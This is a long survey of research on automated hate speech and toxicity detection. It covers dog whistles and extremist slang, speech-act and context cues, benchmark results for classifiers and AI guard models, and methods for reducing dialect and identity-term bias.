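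Dog whistle labels are open to dispute. Kruk and colleagues label a senator's 2003 warning about "terrorists lying in wait" to cripple the economy as an intentional dog whistle against Muslims. The quoted sentence doesn't mention Muslims, and a reader could reasonably take it literally.

### The slang of two extremist forums

De Kock and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from an incel forum and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. (Their dataset shares the name IYKYK with the unrelated collection of posts with reclaimed slurs.) They used a statistical method to select 3,050 candidate words from each forum. Sociologists who specialise in these communities then judged whether someone's use of each word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think that person was a member. The sociologists accepted 1,401 incel words and 399 Stormfront words.

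Seven language models were tested on reproducing these judgements. The best, Llama 3.3, reached an F1 of 0.80 on the incel words and 0.64 on the Stormfront words. Accepting every candidate would have scored 0.63 for incels and only 0.23 for Stormfront, so the higher incel score doesn't mean that the model was better at recognising incel slang. Many incel words also share a few recognisable parts, and without those words the incel score fell to 0.71.

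Showing the models example posts made them accept more words as extremist, including more that were not. De Kock and colleagues suspect that telling the models which forum the posts came from influenced them. A classifier that is told a post comes from an extremist forum could likewise treat ordinary words as extremist.

Example posts were much more useful for working out what a word meant. Given only the word and a general definition of in-group language, Llama 3.3 correctly defined 45% of incel terms. With fuller instructions and ten example posts, it correctly defined 90% of incel terms and 74% of Stormfront terms. Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which are hard to work out from context.

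The experts' question was about group membership, not harm. If someone asked the same question about AAE, "finna" would probably count as in-group vocabulary. De Kock's earlier *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (2024) notes that social groups in general tend to develop their own vocabulary, and that using a group's newest words is a strong sign of belonging to it. A list made this way can help a classifier recognise a community's language, but someone still has to decide which words are evidence of harm.

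### Results from 2026

Newer models still have trouble with coded hate. *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that ten language models gave harmful replies about four times as often to prompts with dog whistles as to prompts with explicit insults. However, the study counted some replies that looked harmless as harmful because of the coded meaning.

New words are particularly hard for classifiers to detect. In a pilot for *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026), widely used moderation services, including Perspective, detected fewer than 20% of 50 sentences containing recently coined Chinese insults. The paper also reports that small language models with a web search tool outperformed much stronger models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. For new slang, up-to-date information may matter more than model size.

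Explanations of how coded language works can help too. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) added a classification of the general mechanisms of coded language to the prompts of three language models. With it, the models were better at detecting coded language in 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts. But people also use codes for harmless reasons, so detecting coded language is not enough to identify hate.

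### Hostility as the basis of the group

A classifier that penalises Stormfront slang may mostly burden people who chose to join a hateful movement, whereas many AAE speakers grew up speaking the dialect. This is a good reason to worry less about a higher false positive rate for white supremacists than for Black writers.

Using a hateful group's slang doesn't make a particular post harmful. One post in the incel data uses the forum's slang to advise another member to exercise for his looks and health. Flagging it because other incels write hateful posts would be a mistake, since that judges the writer by a group average. But if a site bans all supporters of hateful movements, membership is itself a violation and the slang is evidence of it.

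The boundary of a hateful group can also be unclear. *Red Flags and Cherry Picking* (2026) describes incels as extremists, but their common trait is an inability to form romantic relationships. It cites a study in which incels' own accounts of their radicalisation began with isolation, psychological struggles and worries about their appearance. Some people who use incel slang may therefore be in distress, whether or not they share the hatred. "Roping", for example, means suicide, but Llama 3.3 translated it as forming romantic relationships. A moderator who understood the word could offer help to a writer considering suicide.

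### A hostile insider meaning

A second answer is to rely on what insiders mean by the word. This works better because it concerns what the post does. It also explains why a word's link to a group can be evidence either for or against harm.

| Expression | What an outsider may hear | What an insider may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | A mistake | A habit |
| A reclaimed slur between friends | An insult | Affection |
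| "Cosmopolitan" as a dog whistle | Worldly | Jewish, as an accusation |
| Incel slang for exercising | Nothing intelligible | Exercising |

If the classifier reads these expressions as an insider would, it clears the reclaimed slur and the exercise advice and catches the attack on Jews. The same rule works for protected groups and hateful ones. The classifier can use its knowledge of a community to interpret a post, then judge the post by its meaning.

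A coded word's insider meaning is often not enough to show that the speaker is attacking a group. "Inner city" may refer to Black neighbourhoods, but the rest of the sentence shows whether the speaker is demeaning the people who live there. If McCready is right that the coded meaning is deniable and not conventional, a dog whistle on its own is weaker evidence of hostility than a slur. A speaker can also use the coded meaning to criticise it. In 2001 a member of Congress warned that the United States risked turning "its terrorist campaign into a war against Islam". Kruk and colleagues' method counted this as a coded use because it referred to the association of Muslims with terrorism, but the speaker was objecting to hostility towards Muslims.

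### An intention to conceal

A third answer is that hateful groups hide what they mean, while an AAE speaker who says "finna" does not. Concealment can be a sign of bad intentions, but people also have good reasons for it. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that marginalised groups may use coded language for safety, and that people in authoritarian countries use it to avoid censorship. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) studied coded language in ordinary Chinese online reviews, where the hidden message may be that a restaurant's food was bad.

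People who use coded language aren't always trying to hide its meaning. De Kock and colleagues conclude that incels seem to use their slang more to show that they belong than to hide what they mean. Saul adds that people can repeat a dog whistle without knowing it. Her main example is an advertisement from the 1988 US presidential election about Willie Horton, a Black man who committed rape while on leave from prison. The advertisement ran only briefly in a small area, but journalists replayed it in reports about crime and negative campaigning, which spread its racial message much further, though many of them didn't intend this.

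Scholars disagree about whether a dog whistle requires intent, which a classifier usually can't establish from a single post. A policy against attacks on a group could still cover someone who repeats a dog whistle unknowingly, but that person might deserve an explanation instead of a penalty.

### Ordinary users of the same words

Most terms in Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary also have innocent meanings, which may be more common than the coded ones. Antisemites use "bankers" as a code for Jews, for example, but most people who use the word mean people who work in banks.

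Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 out of a million posts are antisemitic, and that the word "bankers" appears in 5% of those and 0.2% of the rest. The word is then 25 times as common in antisemitic posts, but it appears in only 50 of them and in 1,998 other posts. If a filter flagged every post containing the word, 98% of the flagged posts would not be antisemitic. If the 50 posts instead contained a newly coined term that only five other posts used, 91% of the posts flagged for that term would be antisemitic.

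A classifier may wrongly flag members of the group it should protect. "Goy" is a Yiddish word for someone who isn't Jewish, and "baby mama" comes from African American English. Both are in the glossary because hateful groups adopted them. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) notes that models also sometimes misread queer slang as harmful. Critics of a hateful group are also at risk of being flagged. When Kruk and colleagues checked 400 passages, most of the remaining errors were passages that referred to a coded meaning without attacking anyone.

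A word's value as evidence also changes over time. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealised life cycle in which a dog whistle varies in sensitivity (roughly, how reliably insiders pick up the message) and specificity (roughly, how well it stays hidden from everyone else). Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the members of Congress who mentioned Willie Horton in 1988 were very conservative, but that more liberal members soon began to use the name after critics denounced the advertisement about him as racist. A classifier trained on the early speeches could have flagged the critics.

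Updating a list of coded terms is difficult. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) gave several systems a fifth of the known dog whistles in collections of posts from Reddit, Twitter and the far-right network Gab, and tested whether they could find the rest. Existing methods had F-scores of around 5% or less, and the team's own system improved on them by 2 to 20 percentage points. The test may be slightly unfair, because it would count a real dog whistle as an error if the term was missing from the glossary of known terms. Even so, an operator using such a system would need people who know the community to check each suggestion before using it against anyone's posts.

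## Target, speech act and conversation

A classifier that can interpret a coded expression such as "inner city" must still determine what the speaker is doing with it. The most direct evidence is the target of the words, the speech act, and the earlier conversation.

Policies often name the target and the act, as ShieldGemma's does for hate speech, so these features pass the reasons test almost by definition. Annotators seem to use them too, since the target of a slur helped predict which posts the IYKYK annotators wanted to report. Getting a classifier to recognise these features is harder than justifying their use.

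### Speech acts

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as promising, warning and apologising. John Searle later developed this into a general theory of speech acts. "I'll be waiting for you after school" is a promise when a mother says it to her child and a threat when a bully does.

Austin also separated the act from its effect. The bully has made a threat even if the child laughs, and a friendly remark can frighten someone without being a threat.

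A person can also use hostile words without attacking anyone. "He called me an f-word" reports an insult, and mock impoliteness has the form of an insult but expresses affection.

### Assigning a target from pronouns

A simple approach is to guess the target from pronouns. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for chat in the online game World of Tanks. The system sorts messages into six classes: non-toxic, insults, other offensive, hate and harassment, threats, and extremism.

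Two language models classify each message, and the system accepts their answer when they agree, which happens about 94% of the time. A set of rules handles the other 6%. One rule checks what comes before a word that earlier steps have flagged as toxic.

| Before the toxic word | Assumed target | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" or a similar pronoun | Another player | Insult | "you idiot" |
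| "I" or a similar pronoun | The writer | Non-toxic | "I'm an idiot" |
| A game term | The game | Other offensive | "this map is trash" |
| None of these | Nobody | Non-toxic | "what an idiot" |

The idea behind the rule is sensible. In this game "kill that Tiger" refers to a tank, while "kill yourself" is aimed at a person. But word order is a poor guide to the target, as some more invented messages show:

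| Message | Label under the rule | What the writer is doing |
|---|---|---|
| "idiot, you lost us the game" | Non-toxic | Insulting a teammate |
| "I think he's an idiot" | Non-toxic | Insulting a third player |
| "you're no idiot" | Insult | Paying a compliment |
| "did you see him call me an idiot" | Insult | Reporting abuse |
| "arty is an idiot" | Other offensive | Insulting the player who drives the artillery |

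The rule fails on the first message because "you" comes after the insult, and on the second because it has no category for "he". It can't detect negation or reported speech. It also treats "arty" as part of the game, although players use vehicle names to refer to each other.

Guragain and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't handle implied targets or languages that drop pronouns. In Polish, "jesteś idiotą" means "you are an idiot", but the "you" is only in the verb ending.

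The game's data contradicts the rule's treatment of messages without a pronoun. The one-word message "idiot" appears 101 times in the training data, and annotators labelled it an insult 94% of the time. An earlier step in the system looks up exact repeats, which may correct this message but won't help with a new one. In a team game, the target of "idiot" is often whoever just made a mistake, and the message doesn't show who that was.

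Adding the targeting rule and two other refinements raised the system's macro F1 from 0.626 to 0.644. The researchers tested the three together, so the contribution of targeting is unknown.

### Contrast pairs in HateCheck

A contrast pair can show whether a classifier recognises an act or just a word. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases for hate speech classifiers, based partly on interviews with staff at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen kinds of case are hateful, and eleven are harmless but resemble hate. For example, "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights" both contain the word "queer", but only the first is an attack.

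They tested two BERT models, Perspective, and a commercial service called SiftNinja. These systems are now old, but their pattern of errors is still instructive. The table gives the percentage of cases that each system classified correctly.

| Kind of case | First BERT | Second BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with a slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
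| Hate with profanity | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmless profanity | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

All four models flagged reclaimed uses of slurs at least as often as hateful uses. Perspective, for instance, flagged 72% of the reclaimed uses and 66% of the hateful ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets may contain different slurs, but there is no sign in it that the models could distinguish the two uses.

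The near-perfect results on harmless profanity are less impressive than they look. SiftNinja got every case right, but it flagged very little and missed almost all the hate that contained profanity. The other three models caught most of that hate. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that models had seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but few friendly uses of slurs. Or the models may have relied on the name of a group. The hateful cases name one, as in "These [group] should shut the f*** up", while typical harmless cases, such as a complaint about forgotten keys, do not. The first BERT model flagged 79% of neutral sentences that mentioned a group, which fits this explanation.

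HateCheck also shows how a policy determines which targets matter. It counts "I will hurt you" as non-hateful because the sentence doesn't attack a protected group. Flagging it is an error under HateCheck's definition of hate, but would be correct under a policy against threats.

Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because they wanted only cases with clear labels. They also left out anything that can only be understood within a conversation, partly for practical reasons and partly because most hate speech classifiers work on single texts. HateCheck can therefore show that a classifier confuses quotation with attack, but a perfect score wouldn't show that the classifier can recognise a joke between friends.

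### Function and form in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues make the most general case for judging speech acts. They argue that harm lies in what a message does, and that classifiers both flag harmless speech and miss abuse because they rely on vocabulary and surface form.

Their main example is the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult who sends it to a 13-year-old may be isolating the child, while an older brother may be planning a surprise present. No word in the message distinguishes the two. They also argue that acts such as demanding secrecy or extracting money exist in every language, so a classifier that recognised them should work more evenly across languages than one that relies on words.

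They tested existing systems on HateCheck and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten more languages. They chose hateful sentences without slurs, profanity or explicit insults, and harmless sentences that look hateful, such as quotations of hate speech. The multilingual version leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalents.

The study measured how often each system scored a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It compared these results with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences.

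The five systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and another guard model, PolyGuard. They did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The table shows the two larger guard models in four of the languages, with Qwen3Guard first.

| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | Separation | Native speakers |
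|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% / 61% | 9% / 1% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.99 |
| French | 30% / 63% | 12% / 5% | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 29% / 69% | 63% / 16% | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% / 57% | 77% / 40% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.92 |

Three of the four exceptions are in French. The models weren't unusually good at French, but the standard was low because the annotators had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. The English standard is, if anything, too high, because HateCheck kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed. Leaving out English hardly changes the result, since 46 of the remaining 50 combinations still fall short.

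The Hindi row shows why both kinds of error matter. Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in the other languages, but it also missed 77% of the hateful ones, so the lower rate of false alarms is not evidence of fair treatment.

These results are good evidence that the systems are poor at separating hate from harmless sentences that resemble it, but weaker evidence that they base their decisions on form. The guard models are meant to judge requests to an AI system under a broad safety policy, and a model may flag a quoted insult because it applies a different reading of the policy. The hateful and harmless sentences also aren't matched pairs, so they differ in more than their speech act.

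The paper doesn't test a classifier built to recognise acts, so it can't show that one would do better. Suitable test sets for grooming, coercion and scams don't yet exist. All three researchers also have an interest in the idea, because Sabadin and Harding co-founded and work for Tuteliq, which develops systems of this kind, and Kingston advises it. They disclose this, and they tested none of the company's products.

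### What came before

Earlier messages can show whom a message targets or what speech act it performs. Read alone, "A brick is more effective" sounds like building advice, but a Reddit user wrote it in reply to a comment that a woman needed to be hit in the face with a chair.

For *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) collected 6,846 Reddit replies along with the comment that each one answered. One group of annotators saw both comments, and another saw only the reply. Both groups labelled each reply as hate, counter-hate (opposing someone else's hate) or neutral. The two groups' labels differed for 38.3% of the replies.

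Counter-hate was particularly hard to recognise without the parent. Of the replies that annotators labelled counter-hate when they could see the parent, a group that could not see it labelled only 26% counter-hate, 55% neutral and 19% hateful. For example, "You're a sick person" looks like an attack unless the reader can see that it answers a remark about incest.

The 38.3% overstates the effect of context, because different people labelled the two versions and some would have disagreed anyway. A third group that also saw the parent would have shown how much of the change was ordinary disagreement.

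Context has helped classifiers much less than these changes suggest it should. Adding the parent comment raised the F1 of Yu and colleagues' basic model from 0.58 to 0.61. In their best model, 28% of the remaining errors involved negation and 27% rhetorical questions, so many errors still came from the wording of the reply itself.

Other studies have had mixed results. A review in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes gains of two to six F1 points in some experiments and no gain or a loss in others. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained models on 7,388 pairs of English and Danish comments. Their best model had an average F1 of 82% with the parent comment and 81.6% without it. The small difference is surprising because the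 model also had to judge whether each reply agreed with its parent.

One likely reason is that many comments make sense alone, so an average over all comments hides large changes to a few. The parent comment may also be the wrong context, since it can't show that two people have been friends for years, or that a player has just driven a tank off a cliff. And a small model may not learn to combine two comments from a few thousand examples. These studies mostly used small models, so they don't show how much context would help the strongest current ones.

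### Toxicity as an effect

In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) propose that toxicity belongs to an event in which an audience perceives a message as breaking a norm and experiences stress as a result. In their view, a text is never toxic by itself, and adding context to a classifier doesn't go far enough.

They give each part a value between 0 and 1. If v is the perceived violation and s is the stress it causes, the simplest version of their measure is

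toxicity = v × s.

If either is zero, the toxicity is zero. For example, an obscene message in Chinese is toxic only to recipients who can read it.

Under the proposal, a post's toxicity for a group is a weighted average of its scores for each reader. Suppose a post scores 0.9 for the person it attacks and 0 for 99 other readers. With equal weights, its toxicity is only 0.009. If the target gets half the total weight, it is 0.45. The proposal allows extra weight for direct targets, but the developer has to choose how much.

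This definition explains why the same insult can hurt a stranger and amuse a friend, but it can also classify harmless speech as toxic. A homophobic reader may see a gay couple's wedding announcement as a violation of their norms and find it distressing, so the announcement would get a high toxicity score for that reader. Berezin and colleagues require developers to state which norms count, and a developer could exclude the homophobic one, but the choice of norms would then determine the verdict, much as a policy does now.

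The definition also works badly for threats. A threat that the victim laughs off causes no stress, but a site still has good reason to remove it. A classifier that screens posts before publication can only predict the victim's reaction. The researchers warn that measuring stress could justify intrusive surveillance, and they have not tested the proposal in an experiment.

The suggested tests are useful even without the definition. For example, a tester could remove information about the audience and check whether the classifier becomes less certain. If it is equally confident about "don't tell your mum about our chats" with and without the sender's identity, it is not using information it should rely on to classify the message.

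### Requests to AI systems

The danger of a request to an AI system lies in what someone does with the answer. A rough estimate of the expected harm is

chance of misuse × help the answer adds × severity of the result.

Most people who ask how much paracetamol is dangerous want to avoid an overdose, and the packet already gives a safe dose. Few people who ask for a nerve agent recipe could make one, but a single success could kill many people. The thing requested therefore affects all three terms, and its likely use affects the first and third.

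The language of a request is no reason for a classifier to judge it more harshly or leniently, although the classifier must be able to process that language to interpret the request. A working phishing email enables fraud whether it was requested in Swahili or English. Even if requests in one language were harmful more often, that would be evidence about other users.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models and general-purpose models on requests in ten African languages and in English translation. The language model Grok 3 wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each of a set of realistic local scenarios. One scenario concerned fake charities for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A harmless request asked how to register a charity there, and a harmful one asked for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. Native speakers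 labelled the requests and checked the machine translations.

Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of about 53% or less in the African languages. Random guessing would score about 50%, because the requests are split almost evenly between safe and unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the others tended to flag harmless ones. One service could therefore block a Swahili speaker's harmless question, while another could help someone defraud that speaker.

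A model with extra training on African languages scored 90.6%, so poor performance isn't inevitable. But this test is easier than it may appear, because the researchers asked Grok for requests that were either benign or "highly dangerous". The harmful example contains words such as "phishing" and "fake", which a model could use to classify it correctly without working out what the user wanted.

It can be hard to ignore wording consistently. One of the study's prompts told models to judge the user's intended action instead of isolated keywords, but another listed phrases such as "step-by-step" and "without getting caught" as possible signs of unsafe intent. Those phrases can be informative, but a student may also ask for a step-by-step explanation of a chemistry problem.

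### Reading the act from the words

The main objection to relying on targets and speech acts is that a classifier must infer them from words, so it can still make errors about dialect. Suppose a classifier never uses dialect directly and flags a post only if it detects an insult. If it mistakes 2% of harmless standard English posts and 10% of harmless AAE posts for insults, its false positive rate is still five times as high for AAE. A model that classifies "I saw his ass yesterday" as an insult misinterprets the grammar of AAE, in which "his ass" can simply mean "him".

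Törnberg's results make this a realistic concern, because a model that classifies more AAE as angry will probably classify more of it as insulting too. Sabadin and colleagues accept that recognising behaviour requires understanding the language, and that someone still has to decide what counts as a given behaviour.

A classifier can also treat signs of a target, such as the word "you", as a proxy for toxicity. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models' labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

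Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". In a sample of harmless replies deep in discussions, the same substitution reduced the share flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. All seven language models in the study over-flagged comments with "you".

Not every change of verdict was a mistake. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, though many people would consider it an insult, and changing "you" to "they" arguably makes it less rude. But the article recommendation is harmless with either pronoun, and Haiku still over-flagged comments in which no rater had found anything wrong.

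In a subset of replies, human raters who could see the parent comment called 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, who couldn't. But Haiku became no better at handling "you" when Yue and Vance gave it the parent comment. Under the human labels, toxicity fell slightly as discussions grew deeper. Haiku's labels wrongly showed a rise, partly because deeper replies contain more "you". Among replies, giving Haiku the parent comment made this distortion larger.

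As the objection shows, choosing better features doesn't guarantee fairer decisions, but it does make mistakes easier to identify. If a classifier labels a post as an insult aimed at the reader, a speaker of the dialect can say whether that is true, whereas a developer can't tell from a toxicity score of 0.8 what the classifier got wrong. The label may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so the developer also needs to test matched messages in both dialects and check that the same speech act gets the same label in each.

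## Removing identity-correlated features: methods and effects

A developer who runs matched messages through a classifier may find that it gives higher harm scores to African American English (AAE). One response is suppression, which means training or editing the classifier so that its decisions no longer depend on a chosen feature. The opposite response is to teach the classifier more about the dialect so that it can interpret AAE posts correctly.

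### When removal costs nothing

Suppression costs nothing if harm is independent of the feature once the message's content and context are known:

Pr(harm | content, context, feature) = Pr(harm | content, context),

and if the classifier can still work out the content and context without the feature. Content here means what the message says and does. Context means who is writing to whom, and what came before.

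Dialect grammar doesn't affect whether a text is harmful, because a threat in African American English (AAE) is as much a threat as the same one in standard English. But a classifier that can no longer recognise AAE grammar may misclassify "I saw his ass yesterday", which can simply mean "I saw him yesterday", as an insult. The developer therefore needs to keep the dialect from raising the score while preserving the classifier's ability to interpret it.

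Developers should remove the learned link between "gay" and toxicity, but keep the word itself in the text. The word adds no evidence of harm once the classifier has identified whom a post is about and what it says about them. But without information about who is meant, the classifier couldn't distinguish "gay people belong in prison" from "murderers belong in prison."

With a reclaimed slur, the feature changes what the message means. Masking the slur makes a stranger's "dinner at eight, f-words" look like an ordinary invitation. Removing information about the sender makes the stranger's message identical to a friend's. Either way, the classifier has to give one verdict on two different acts. If a share p of the posts that now look alike are harmful, its error rate on them is at least

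min(p, 1 − p).

If friends sent 70 of 100 such messages and strangers sent the other 30 as insults, even the best possible classifier would make 30 errors using only the remaining text.

Veitch and colleagues, who defined counterfactual invariance, call a label's association with a property such as dialect "purely spurious" if, once the property is known, the part of the text that it doesn't influence contains all the text's information about the label. They proved that, for such associations and under some further assumptions, the invariant model that does best on the training data is also the best invariant model for data where the association is stronger, weaker or reversed. Suppression can therefore help a classifier used on a new site. But the proof assumes that the overall share of harmful posts stays the same, and the association isn't purely spurious if annotators react to AAE grammar,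 because the grammar then influences their labels.

Such annotators also make it hard to measure how much suppression reduces accuracy, because a classifier can make better decisions and still match fewer of their labels.

### Measures of fairness

Researchers usually compare a classifier's results across groups, but they don't all compare the same thing.

| Measure | What should be equal across groups |
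|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | The share of harmless posts that the classifier flags |
| Equalized odds | The share of harmless posts it flags and the share of harmful posts it catches |
| Predictive parity | The share of flagged posts that are harmful (precision) |
| Disparate impact | The share of all posts that it flags, or that it clears |

Equalized odds and predictive parity can conflict. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful posts and flags 5% of harmless ones in each of two dialects, so it satisfies equalized odds. If 100 of 1,000 posts in dialect A and 200 of 1,000 in dialect B are harmful, it flags 80 harmful and 45 harmless posts in A, and 160 harmful and 40 harmless posts in B. Its precision is 64% in A and 80% in B, so it fails predictive parity.

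Equal false positive rates can also hide unequal protection. A classifier that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero for every group but protects none of them. In Kim and colleagues' test of prompt filters, OpenAI's moderation service caught fewer of the harmful prompts in AAE, which false positive rates alone would not have shown.

Disparate impact is the only one of these measures that needs no harm labels, which is useful when the labels are biased. But it treats any difference in flagging between groups as suspect, even if one group's posts really are more often harmful.

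All four measures depend on the threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, 2019) proposed alternatives based on AUC, the chance that a random harmful comment scores higher than a random harmless one. To look for false positives on comments that mention gay people, a tester compares harmless comments that mention them with harmful comments that don't. A low AUC means the harmless comments often score higher, so many thresholds would produce false positives. To look for misses, the tester compares harmful comments that mention gay people with harmless comments that don't.

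An earlier Jigsaw measure, pinned AUC, gave one number per group. Borkan and colleagues note that one type of bias could hide another in that number, which also varied with the share of harmful comments in each group. Their own AUC measures don't detect small shifts in scores. If every comment about gay people scores slightly too high, but no harmless comment scores above a harmful one, the AUC stays at 1. They therefore added a measure that compares the scores of harmful comments about a group with those of other harmful comments, and does the same for harmless ones.

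### Adding harmless examples of identity terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how Jigsaw reduced its early toxicity model's bias against "gay" and similar words by adding harmless uses of them to the training data. "Gay" had appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The full dataset contained 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages.

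The team listed 51 identity terms and looked for those unusually common in toxic comments. For each of these, they added enough harmless text containing the term to bring its toxic share down to the dataset average. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. The 4,620 additions came from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed were harmless. In a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were.

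To test the result, they inserted identity terms into sentence templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. They then measured how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate, and added up the differences:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR for the term|.

They calculated the same sum for false negatives. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia.

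| | Original | Random additions | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False negative difference | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

Balancing reduced the variation in false positives by 29% without increasing the variation in false negatives, and the AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed. The control shows that extra data alone didn't produce the improvement. The condition for harmless removal predicts this result, since balancing weakens the link between "gay" and toxicity but leaves the word visible to the classifier.

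The method requires someone to list the affected terms in advance. The templates are also much simpler than real comments, so the test doesn't measure how well the balanced model handles sarcasm or a long argument. Adding harmless examples also doesn't correct mistaken labels, such as when harmless AAE posts are labeled as harmful.

Whether the remaining differences hurt anyone depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. On that site, comments containing the word "gay" might appear sooner than others. A site that deletes high-scoring comments would instead make it harder to talk about being gay.

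### Adversarial training

A developer can't easily list every word and construction that marks a dialect. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried to remove dialect information from the classifier's internal representation of a post. An encoder turned the post into a list of numbers, a classifier used those numbers to predict the harm label, and an adversary used them to predict whether the post was in African American English (AAE).

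They first trained the encoder and classifier in the usual way. They then alternated between two steps. In one, they trained the adversary to detect AAE by minimising the average of

L(D(E(x)), z),

where L is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. In the other, they held the adversary fixed and trained the encoder and classifier to minimise the average of

α × L(C(E(x)), y) + (1 − α) × L(D(E(x)), 0.5).

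The α term rewards correct harm labels. The other term is smallest when the adversary gives every post a 50% chance of being AAE, which means it can't detect the dialect from the numbers. The team set α to 0.05, so hiding the dialect had 19 times the weight of predicting harm. A large α caused overfitting, and an α near zero made the classifier inaccurate.

They applied the method to the two Twitter datasets in which Sap and colleagues had found dialect bias. The table shows false positive rates on AAE tweets and accuracy on all tweets.

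| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Founta: wrongly called abusive | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta: wrongly called hateful | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Founta: accuracy | 81.2% | 80.3% |
| Davidson: wrongly called offensive | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson: wrongly called hateful | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Davidson: accuracy | 91.9% | 90.7% |

The method helped a little on the Founta data and not at all on the Davidson data. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set as toxic, leaving only 49 that could become false positives. The rise in the false positive rate from 38.3% to 42.6% is therefore about two tweets. But the Davidson classifier also failed to improve on 20,000 ordinary AAE tweets, which the team assumed were all harmless. It classified 23.7% as offensive before adversarial training and 24.3% after.

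Longer adversarial training removed more dialect information, but accuracy dropped sharply after six to eight rounds. Some of that drop may be harmless, because a classifier that penalises AAE scores higher on these labels. The encoder may also have discarded words needed to understand the posts. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the test labels came from the same annotators as the training labels. The team also didn't report how many harmful AAE tweets the classifier missed.

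Identity information may remain in an encoder's output even when the adversary trained to detect it can only guess. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders on tweets for two tasks unrelated to race: predicting whether an emoji in the tweet was positive or negative, and predicting whether the tweet mentioned another user. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the writer's race from its output. The race labels were inferred from location and wording, and the tweets were balanced so that guessing would be right half the time.

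| | Race recovered, ordinary training | Race recovered, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji task | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention task | 71.5% | 63.1% |

On the emoji task, the original adversary was right 49% of the time, so the removal seemed complete. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same tweets, reached 56%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. Using five adversaries at once lowered recovery to 54.8% but also reduced accuracy on the emoji task from 67.4% to 63.8%.

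Rare words may explain part of the leak, because they appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to remove them. Grammatical cues also remained, since the new classifiers consistently identified the race label of "Going over Bae house", which has the unmarked possessive of AAE.

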